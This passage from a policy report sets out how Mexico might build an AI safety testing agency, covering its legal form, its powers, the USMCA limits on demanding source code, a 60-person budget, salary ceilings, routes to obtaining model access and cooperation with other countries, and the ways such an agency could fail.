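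| Foreign evaluations | Mexico would get expert results for almost nothing | Foreign testers choose the questions and may withhold the answers | No Mexican contact |

A unit within ATDT would be the fastest to create. ATDT could use the unit's findings when it gives its opinion on a ministry's purchase, and its cybersecurity directorate could warn the affected institutions the same day. But the unit would be a poor choice to evaluate ATDT's own customs models, so another body should do that.

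A consortium of universities and public research centres would avoid some of that conflict, much as India divides its safety research among institutions. SECIHTI could fund the network through the research system it already runs. One university might test models in Mayan languages while another examined computer security. Such a network would be hard to sustain, because a professor with classes to teach and a two-year grant cannot promise to be available for emergencies at any hour.

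A Latin American institute makes sense for research that every country in the region needs. If testers in Bogotá find that a model becomes less safe in Spanish, those in Mexico City should not have to repeat the study. Ricaurte and colleagues recommend regional cooperation on data protection in AI systems, and the region's data authorities have already coordinated an action on ChatGPT. But a government might hesitate to share details of an unfixed security flaw with a dozen other governments. A regional institute could publish common tests while each country handled its own emergencies.

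Mexico should use foreign evaluations in any case. The British institute publishes summaries and free testing software, so starting from nothing would waste money. Relying completely on foreign evaluations would be risky, because foreign governments test for their own priorities and can change them, as the US centre did when it stopped publishing its reports. They also have no duty to share confidential findings with Mexico.

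Mexico should probably start with a university consortium that tests models and one designated federal office that takes incident reports around the clock. ATDT's cybersecurity directorate could host that office, which would have to send copies of serious reports to the consortium so that it could not ignore them without the consortium knowing. If the testers then found serious faults that companies refused to fix, Congress would have much better evidence for creating an agency with stronger powers.

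## What powers, money and staff would a Mexican AI safety agency need?

A Mexican AI safety agency could do useful work with about 60 people and 166 million pesos (a little over 9 million dollars) a year. An ordinary law would give it most of the protection it needs, and its most important legal power would be to require developers to answer its questions. Funding is easier to design than staffing or legal powers, because federal pay rules would make the right people hard to hire and the USMCA limits what the agency could demand from American companies.

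### Choosing a legal form

President Sheinbaum could set up a testing unit by decree. She issued ATDT's internal regulation in January 2025 without a vote in Congress, and the Diario Oficial de la Federación had published changes to it by September. The unit could open within weeks, borrow engineers from the AI Factory and sign testing agreements. But a president could close it just as quickly, and a minister could reassign its director at any time.

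A decree can also place some duties on companies. On 14 October 2026, Sheinbaum issued one on protecting children online, which is described in ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide for trade compliance staff. Digital platforms must keep a 24-hour contact point, preserve evidence and alert the authorities immediately. The decree contains no penalties, but Sheinbaum said a law with penalties would follow if platforms ignored it. Its legal basis is two articles of the children's rights law. No comparable statute covers AI incidents, so a similar decree for AI developers would be easier to challenge.

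An act of Congress could create a decentralised body with much stronger protection. The law could give the director a seven-year term, one year longer than a president's, require Senate approval of the appointment, and allow dismissal only for listed causes such as corruption. A president who disliked the agency's findings would then have to keep the director or ask Congress to change the law. While one coalition controls Congress, it could make that change, but the attempt would be public.

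Constitutional autonomy is much harder to obtain and gives a body's budget only limited protection. INE, the electoral institute, has that status, yet its funding was the main dispute over the 2027 budget. Melgar (2026), in *Aprueban en lo general el Presupuesto 2027 tras ríspido debate*, reported a cut of 6,000 million pesos. Two days later the deputies finished approving the budget without changing the original proposal, according to El Imparcial's *Cámara de Diputados avala gasto público de 10.6 billones de pesos* (2026). The reported cut would fund a 60-person AI agency for 36 years.

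No legal form guarantees an agency's funding. Mexico's former science law set a target of 1 per cent of GDP for research, and no government came close to meeting it, so a minimum budget that Congress wrote into the agency's law might not be met either. Splitting the funding would work better. If SECIHTI paid university testers under multi-year contracts and the federal budget paid the agency's own staff, a cut to one group's funding would leave the other group working.

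The best choice is a decentralised body, with a small unit created by decree to start the work while Congress debates the law. The body should belong to SECIHTI's sector rather than ATDT's, because ATDT builds many of the government systems that the body would test. But SECIHTI promotes AI projects, including the Coatlicue supercomputer, so the law should bar the ministry from giving the director instructions about individual tests.

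### Four powers

The agency would need few legal powers, but each should be in its founding law:

- **Information.** Developers would have to answer written questions about a named model within, say, ten working days. The agency could fine a company that refused or gave misleading answers, but not for what its model says.
- **Incident reports.** Developers and public bodies would have to report serious failures by a fixed deadline.
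- **Publication.** The director could publish results without a minister's approval.
- **Referral.** The agency could send its findings to Cofepris, the banking commission or Profeco, which would decide on any penalty under their own laws.

The deadline for reporting an incident should run from the moment a company learns of it. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In the Australian Medicare case, a five-day rule would have required a warning by 17 August, at least 24 days before OpenAI's email.

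The power to publish also needs a limit. Article 27 of the Cámara de Diputados' *Presupuesto de Egresos 2026* requires ministries and decentralised bodies to post all publicly funded evaluations and studies on their websites. If an agency test found a way to make a model explain how to produce nerve gas, immediate publication would be reckless. Transparency law lets public bodies withhold some information on security grounds, but the agency's own law should set the rule for such cases, for example by allowing a 90-day delay while the developer fixes the fault.

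Whether to let the agency suspend dangerous models too is a harder choice, but Congress should leave this power out at first. A suspension could cut off hospitals and schools, and a new team might order one on weak evidence. The drawback is that waiting for another regulator could take weeks, during which anyone could use the model to cause harm. The agency could ask Profeco to use its existing power to suspend dangerous products, and the results would show whether that route is fast enough.

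### What the USMCA allows

Two rules in the digital trade chapter of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* matter most for an AI agency. One of them, Article 19.16 in the text published by Global Affairs Canada, bars governments from demanding access to software's source code, or to any algorithm expressed in that code, "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software".

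The exception lets a "regulatory body or judicial authority" obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. The inclusion of "inspection" and "examination" suggests that officials don't need to suspect a breach first, but "specific" suggests that they must name the product and the purpose. A standing order for every developer to hand over code would therefore probably fail.

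A university consortium would not qualify as a "regulatory body", and a testing institute without legal powers might not either. The information power would help the agency qualify, and its law should expressly call it a regulatory body for this purpose.

The campaign group Public Citizen (2025) calls the exception limited and argues that the agreement's digital rules could be disastrous for the regulation of technology companies. The industry association CCIA (2025) replies to such critics that the rules have been flexible enough to allow changes in domestic law. Public Citizen's concern is valid for any regulator that routinely needs to read code, but an agency that tests AI models would rarely need to, because testers learn most by giving a model tasks and studying its answers. If the United States objected to a Mexican testing law, Mexico could cite CCIA's description of the rules as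 flexible.

It is less clear whether the agreement's rules on source code and algorithms cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The agreement defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem, which fits weights poorly, and weights are not source code in the ordinary sense. ICPA notes that the chapter does not expressly address weights or training data, and ICPA has found no completed panel ruling on any part of the chapter. Demanding weights would be legally uncertain and would create a serious security risk, since anyone who stole them would have the whole model.

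Under the second rule, Article 19.12, no country may require a company to use or locate computing facilities on its territory "as a condition for conducting business in that territory". The neighbouring article, on moving data across borders, has an exception for legitimate public policy objectives. Article 19.12 does not, so Mexico would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which are harder to use. This makes Saptiva's proposed safe harbour for companies that use infrastructure certified in Mexico legally doubtful. It would be formally optional, but a company might argue that the ordinary route was so slow that it had no real choice.

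The digital trade chapter does not cover government purchases, so Mexico could require local data storage or access to code in its own contracts. Canada has explored this option, asking suppliers in August 2025 about a cloud service that would keep government data inside the country. For larger contracts, though, the agreement's procurement chapter limits how far Mexico can discriminate against American suppliers.

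The table applies these rules to demands on a developer based in the United States.

| Demand | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Permitted | The report need not contain code |
| Provide safety test results and technical documents | Permitted | The documents can describe the model without including code |
| Let the agency test the model before release | Probably permitted | Using software does not reveal its source code, but Mexican developers must face the same rule |
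| Provide code for the inspection of a named model | Permitted | The exception covers it if a regulatory body asks and protects the code |
| Store federal data in Mexico under a government contract | Permitted | The digital trade chapter does not cover procurement |
| Name a representative to receive legal notices | Doubtful | The services chapter bars a compulsory local office, so the rule should ask only for a contact |
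| Hand over weights before sale | Doubtful | The chapter does not mention weights |
| Deposit source code before sale | Barred | It would be a condition of sale |
| Run the model on servers in Mexico | Barred | It would be a condition of doing business |

The agreement protects only companies from its member countries, so a Chinese developer could not invoke it. Mexico should still apply the same rules to all companies, because their models pose the same dangers and stricter rules for some would need their own justification.

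### What the 2026 review changed

The USMCA's joint review left these rules as they were. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement in its current form, which triggered annual reviews. The agreement stays fully in force until July 2036, and the three leaders can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). As of 18 October, ICPA had found no legally effective change to the digital trade chapter and no formal proposal from the three countries on AI source code or weights.

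Negotiators have concentrated on other subjects. USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* describes talks on rules of origin, economic security, steel, aluminium and cars. Economy minister Marcelo Ebrard said in October that he expected the next round before the end of the year. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen* argues for strengthening the digital chapter without renegotiating it.

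The yearly reviews matter more to an AI agency than any change in wording, because they give the United States a regular occasion to complain. Under such pressure, Canada agreed during wider trade talks in June 2025 to withdraw a digital services tax that mainly affected large American companies, though no panel had ruled against it. Mexico depends even more on exports to the United States than Canada does. According to ICPA, a Mexican trade official said in September that the list of American requests had grown from 54 points to about 90, though he described the additions as details of existing requests.

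Mexico can reduce this risk by copying rules that its partners already use or are considering, and incident reporting would be a good place to start. Canada held a consultation from July to September 2026 on subjects that included tracking serious AI incidents. If both countries adopted the same reporting form, Washington would find it harder to call Mexico's version a trade barrier. Senator Zapata Bello told Garduño in 2025 that he wanted Mexican standards to match those of its North American partners.

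### A budget for 60 people

Under the federal pay scale, a deputy director (*subdirector*) earns about 35,000 to 55,000 pesos a month before tax, an area director about 60,000 to 100,000 and a director general about 150,000. The budget below uses salaries within those ranges and an exchange rate of 18 pesos to the dollar.

| Item | Calculation | Million pesos a year |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 × 150,000 × 12 months | 1.8 |
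| Team leaders | 6 × 90,000 × 12 | 6.5 |
| Senior testers | 25 × 65,000 × 12 | 19.5 |
| Junior testers | 14 × 40,000 × 12 | 6.7 |
| Incident officers | 6 × 40,000 × 12 | 2.9 |
| Lawyers and support staff | 8 × 45,000 × 12 | 4.3 |
| Bonuses, social security and payroll tax | 35% of the 41.7 million above | 14.6 |
| Tests of commercial models | 12 models × 40 tasks × 10 attempts × 500 dollars | 43.2 |
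| Rented chips for downloadable models | 16 chips × 8,760 hours × 3 dollars | 7.6 |
| Offices, equipment, security and travel | 60 people × 400,000 pesos | 24.0 |
| Contracts with universities | Fixed amount | 20.0 |
| Reserve | 10% of the 151.1 million above | 15.1 |
| **Total** | | **166.2** |

The agency needs six incident officers because staffing the incident desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays. The figure of 500 dollars per attempt is based on the British institute's limit of 100 million tokens for its hardest hacking test, at an assumed average price of 5 dollars per million tokens. Most tests would cost far less, so the budget line leaves room for a few very expensive ones. If developers gave the agency free access, as they often do for government testers, the total would fall to about 119 million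 pesos.

SECIHTI receives more than 30 billion pesos a year, mostly for scholarships, researchers and research centres. The agency's 166 million pesos would be about half of 1 per cent of that, and 16 pesos in every million of the 10.6 trillion peso federal budget for 2027.

Secretaría de Hacienda's *Distribución del gasto por unidad responsable* (2025) gives ATDT 3,010 million pesos for 2025, but the ministry's *Calendario mensual de presupuesto autorizado por unidad responsable* (2025) assigns 2,688 million of that to the postal service. The remaining 322 million had to cover the space agency, two other bodies and a legal and technology directorate. CEFP, the budget research centre of the Chamber of Deputies, reports that ATDT's funds rose in 2026. Even so, if ATDT had to pay for the AI safety agency out of its existing budget, some of its other work would suffer noticeably.

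The deputies approved the 2027 budget in November, so an agency created in 2027 would have no money of its own until 2028 unless the finance ministry moved some from elsewhere. Mexico could realistically assemble a first team of at most 15 or 20 people in 2027, on loan from ATDT, SECIHTI and universities.

### Pay and the ceiling on salaries

No public servant in Mexico may earn more than the president, whose pay is a little under 200,000 pesos a month before tax. The budgeted salaries are well below that ceiling, but the government's rules for setting pay beneath it are a harder limit. Under the *Manual de Percepciones de los Servidores Públicos* (2025), a post's grade depends on points from a job valuation system and reflects the post's duties and rank. This favors a manager with 30 subordinates over a chemist with a rare skill but no subordinates.

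Recent savings measures make this worse. In 2025 the government froze senior salaries and told ministries not to fill vacancies for deputy directors general, because it planned to abolish or downgrade those posts, according to El Cronista's *No habrá aumento salarial para este sector de trabajadores* (2025). That grade, between area director and director general, would have suited the agency's best specialists.

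Experienced machine-learning engineers in Mexico earn roughly 80,000 to 150,000 pesos a month in private companies, and those who work remotely for American firms can earn more. A senior tester on 65,000 would earn between 43 and 81 per cent of the private rate. Britain's institute has advertised packages of up to 145,000 pounds a year for its most senior engineers, or about 290,000 pesos a month, which is more than any Mexican official could legally receive.

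*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the same problem across poorer countries, where local organisations cannot match the salaries and computing power that large companies offer abroad. It cites an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers move to another country. CEFP mentions the OECD's view that Mexico's digital authorities need more power to develop talent in government.

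Article 127 of the Constitution offers a partial solution. It normally bars officials from earning as much as their boss, but it makes an exception for qualified technical work, as long as total pay stays within half of the president's. That would allow a salary of about 95,000 pesos. Paying all 25 senior testers that amount would add 13 million pesos, or 8 per cent, to the budget, including benefits and the reserve. This is cheap compared with training replacements every year, but the finance ministry would have to approve the posts and might fear that other ministries would ask for the same.

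The agency could also borrow staff, such as a microbiology professor who tests models two days a week while keeping a university salary and pension. Young engineers might accept lower pay for two or three years because few other jobs in Mexico would let them study unreleased models. Many would then leave for the companies whose models they had tested, so the law should require a waiting period. It should be short, since in 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a ten-year ban on such moves by senior officials.

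### Getting access to models

The agency could start by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it would need to rent chips but wouldn't need permission. Many companies and public bodies prefer these models because they can run them on their own computers. Testers can also study what happens when a user removes the safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, so this work would cover what people can already misuse but miss the newest dangers.

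For commercial models, the agency has four ways to obtain access, and it should use them together.

Voluntary agreements are the quickest way to get access to models. A good agreement would give the testers the model a fixed number of days before release, a version with fewer safeguards, notice of major updates and the right to publish a summary. Mexico would have to offer something in return, because developers already have British and American testers. Its best offer is work that those testers are less likely to do, such as checking whether safeguards hold in Mexican Spanish, Nahuatl or Maya. A company can still refuse to sign, or sign and then deliver the model too late for thorough testing, such as two days before launch.

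Public contracts give Mexico more leverage. ATDT already sets the rules for federal software purchases, so it could require suppliers to let the agency test any model they sell to the government and to report incidents within 24 hours. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists the protection of source code and the ban on forced local storage among the agreement's main binding commitments, but neither applies to procurement, so neither would prevent these requirements. The clauses should also bind the developer, because ministries often buy software from a local reseller that knows little about the model. They would not cover apps that no public body buys, even if millions of Mexicans use them.

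The agency would need a legal power to demand information from companies that offer AI apps in Mexico. Congress could limit this power to models with more than a million monthly users in the country, which would include the popular assistants and exempt nearly every Mexican start-up. Article 16 of the Constitution requires an authority to put its demand in writing and state its legal basis, so the agency would need good lawyers from the first day. If a foreign company refused, collecting a fine would be slow, but the agency could publish the refusal, and the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT) could consider it before the government bought anything else from that company.

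Sharing evaluations with other countries would save the agency the most money. It could run its Spanish-language tests on the British institute's free software and trade them for other countries' tests in biology or computer security. Qiao and colleagues recommend coordinating evaluations so that countries can compare and check each other's evidence. Exchanging results on unreleased models is harder because testers normally promise the developer confidentiality. Mexico should therefore ask developers to agree in advance that it may share findings with named foreign institutes.

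The agency might combine all four in a typical year. It could test five open-weight models without asking anyone, four commercial models under voluntary agreements and three under government contracts. These would add up to the 12 models in the budget if the open-weight models went through the same hardest tasks as the others. The agency would use its legal power only if a company had an incident and refused to explain it.

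### International cooperation

Governments with AI safety institutes have worked together in a network since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya's membership shows that a country can take part without building frontier models or having a large laboratory.

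Mexico could give the network a Latin American member, which it lacked at its founding. In 2025, members tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili but not Spanish. Mexico could offer to lead similar tests in Spanish with universities in Colombia, Chile and Spain.

The agency's legal form would also affect how it could work with foreign governments. Mexican law lets ministries and decentralised bodies sign agreements with foreign government bodies without sending them to the Senate as treaties, although the foreign ministry reviews them. A decentralised agency could therefore sign its own agreement with the British institute. A university consortium could cooperate on research, but foreign governments would be more reluctant to give it details of an unfixed security flaw.

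A larger opportunity may come through the G20, which includes Mexico. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments have not yet agreed on a text, and the G20 decides by consensus, so the final version may be vague. It would also be a political commitment that no court could enforce.

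Mexico should still use the negotiations to seek a practical agreement that every G20 government will name one office to receive AI incident reports at any hour, and that developers will warn a country's office when their models enter that country's systems. The Medicare case gives Australia a reason to support the idea, and most governments could agree to it without settling their larger disputes over AI. The proposal would be more convincing if Mexico had already opened such an office, which Sheinbaum could do by decree before the summit.

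### How the agency could fail

An agency can continue to exist long after it has stopped being useful. The next table lists the most likely failures, each with a sign that someone outside the agency could check.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Testers leave for private companies | More than a fifth of technical posts stay empty for six months | Use the pay exception for specialists and borrow more university staff |
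| Developers stop cooperating | The agency tests every commercial model only after release | Add access clauses to public contracts and use the information power |
| Ministers suppress bad news | Completed reports wait months for publication, and none criticises a federal system | Publish automatically after 90 days |
| The finance ministry starves it | Salaries continue while spending on computing falls | Publish the amount requested, approved and actually spent |
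| Nobody reports incidents | The agency learns of most serious cases from the press | Shorten the deadline and fine a company that concealed a case |
| It starts to police opinions | Staff spend time on political posts and satire | Exclude political speech from its mandate |
| Companies capture it | Every model passes, or the director soon joins a developer | Bring in foreign reviewers and enforce the waiting period |
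| Trade pressure weakens it | The government delays a rule after an American complaint | Match Canadian or European wording and defend the rule publicly |

Some of these signs can mislead. A year without a critical report might mean that the government's systems worked well, and a rise in reported incidents might mean that companies had become more honest. Outside researchers should therefore repeat a few of the agency's tests each year. If they often find serious faults that the agency missed, its methods are poor. If they find faults that the agency reported privately but never published, somebody is stopping it from publishing.

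Underfunded computing is the failure most likely to go unnoticed. Dismissing 25 testers would make the news, but halving their computing budget would look like ordinary austerity. The testers would then run shorter tests with fewer attempts, and a dangerous model would be more likely to look safe. The agency should therefore state in every report how many attempts it made and how many tokens it used, so that readers can judge how thorough the test was.
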